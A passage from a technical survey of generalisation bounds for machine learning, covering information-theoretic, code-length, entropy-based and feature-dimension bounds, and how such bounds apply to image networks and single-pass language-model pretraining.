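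This happens for a large share of the possible combinations of algorithm and distribution whenever the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples. Knowing the algorithm helps only partly. Suppose there are 11 labels and the true rule is a weighted sum of the inputs, modulo 11, with more unknown weights than examples. The algorithm looks for a rule in a small preferred family, and usually finds one that fits the training data whether or not the family contains the true rule. The population error may therefore be either 0 or 10/11, and the data do not show which. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot both learn such problems well and reliably estimate its own performance from the training data. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far these results apply to existing bounds for neural networks.

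Bounds that depend on both the algorithm and the data distribution, such as the mutual information and all versions of CMI, can avoid this limitation. When the training error is zero, the loss-based information gives the exact average gap. However, the distribution is unknown in practice, so one must estimate the information from further data or make assumptions. The bounds also usually hold only on average. Frey and colleagues show that this cannot always be fixed, using an example where the average bound shrinks as 1/√n but no comparable high-probability bound with the usual logarithmic dependence on δ can shrink faster than 1/log n. For 50,000 training examples, ignoring constants, these rates are 0.0045 and 0.092.

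Code-length bounds do not depend on the data distribution, so they are tight only when a good model happens to have a short code. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this difficulty with functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, calculated modulo 19. Suppose we know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The rule f(x) = x fits, but so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which gives 9 instead of 0 at x = 0. The first rule is one of 361 linear functions, and the second is one of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. If we fix either class in advance, specifying a rule within it takes at most log 361, or 5.9 nats. The theory therefore gives the same guarantee against overfitting for both classes, but we cannot use it to predict which class will fit the data.

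Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data, we can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but not both. Learning from past problems which hypothesis class to prefer requires an assumption of its own. They propose, as an ideal, preferring short computer programs that can draw on existing knowledge, though no computer can apply this preference exactly.

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, instead prove a bound that depends on a property of the data, its Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly the distribution spreads its probability over possible examples. The bound covers any algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, and contains no parameter count. It also gives a reason why random labels are harmful. Ten equally likely labels add log 10 to the entropy, which multiplies the necessary amount of data by about ten, because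 that amount grows exponentially with the entropy. For images, however, the bound is too large to be useful even without random labels, since an entropy of only 100 bits would require around 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and Wang show that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general, so a useful bound for images must also take into account how the labels depend on the images.

### A measure that falls as networks grow

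A rival approach relies on a network's learned features having a small dimension. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, define the pointwise Riemannian dimension. For each layer, they count the directions in which the features vary noticeably across the dataset, multiply this number by the combined widths of that layer and the next, and add up the results. The bound on the gap is of order √(dimension/n), and it can stay the same or fall in a wider network if the features vary in fewer directions.

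| Network and data | Parameters, millions | Riemannian dimension, millions | √(dimension/n) | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64, MNIST | 6.0 | 64.3 | 32.7 | 2.1% |
| Fully connected, width 4,096, MNIST | 114.9 | 48.0 | 28.3 | 2.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 8.8 | 13.3 | 7.5% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 7.0% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.72 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 5.8% |

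The dimension fell at every step as the fully connected networks grew wider, while the parameter count rose nineteenfold. It also fell as the ResNets grew deeper, except for a rise at ResNet-32. Few complexity measures fall as networks grow. The generalisation gap also fell for the ResNets, but it rose and fell without a clear trend for the fully connected networks, so the dimension only partly tracks the gap. All the bounds are far above 1, and most of the dimensions are larger than the parameter count.

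The fall is also hard to interpret. In the first layer, where the features are just the images, the number of directions drops from 384 in ResNet-20 to 0 in ResNet-110. Both networks receive the same images, so the drop must come from the size of the weights, which affects the count, or from how finely the method counts directions, which Li and Xu optimise for each network. It cannot come from better features. Their unconditional theorem also depends on the unknown data distribution. Calculating the dimension from training data alone requires a further condition, and they leave proving it for real networks as an open problem.

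### Language models that pass over their text about once

The generalisation gap is natural to study for image classifiers, which are trained on the same examples many times. If most of the text in language-model pretraining appears only about once, the loss on each new batch, measured just before the weights are updated, is a loss on new text. Its average over many batches estimates the population loss at that stage of training without a generalisation theorem. The final model may still do slightly better on its training text than on new text, but a single pass gives it little opportunity to memorise.

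Applying the usual bounds to this case requires deciding what counts as an example. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters is trained on 20 billion tokens, and its weights hold the full 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured on random strings, or 2.5 billion nats in total. If every token were an independent example, the input-output bound for a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1 would be √(2.5/40), or 0.25. But the tokens within a document depend strongly on one another. If the documents are independent and contain 1,000 tokens each, there are only 20 million examples, and the bound rises to 7.9. It may be higher still, because web pages often contain copied text and so are not fully independent.

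One way to deal with the dependence is to assume a statistical model of text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) does this for deep transformers and derives bounds that depend on the architecture, the vocabulary size, and the number and length of the documents. The bounds apply to text that follows the assumed model, but they don't show how closely real language follows it.

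Another approach replaces the parameter count with the number of active features inside the model. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 bits and 15.62 bits for guessing uniformly among all tokens. The model predicts about as well as a uniform guess among 165 tokens, but the bound guarantees only the equivalent of a guess among 29,000. For Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.43 and 17.97 for guessing. These figures used a calibration set of 200,000. With 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rose to 20.11 bits and became vacuous.

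The gap matters more in fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and models often go through them repeatedly, but the recent certificates are also strongest there. Every bound discussed here assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, yet users often give a model tasks unlike those in its training data. Zhu and colleagues extend their guarantee to a different distribution by using labelled examples from it. The formula then no longer includes the code length, and the remaining Hoeffding term is the same bound an ordinary test set gives.
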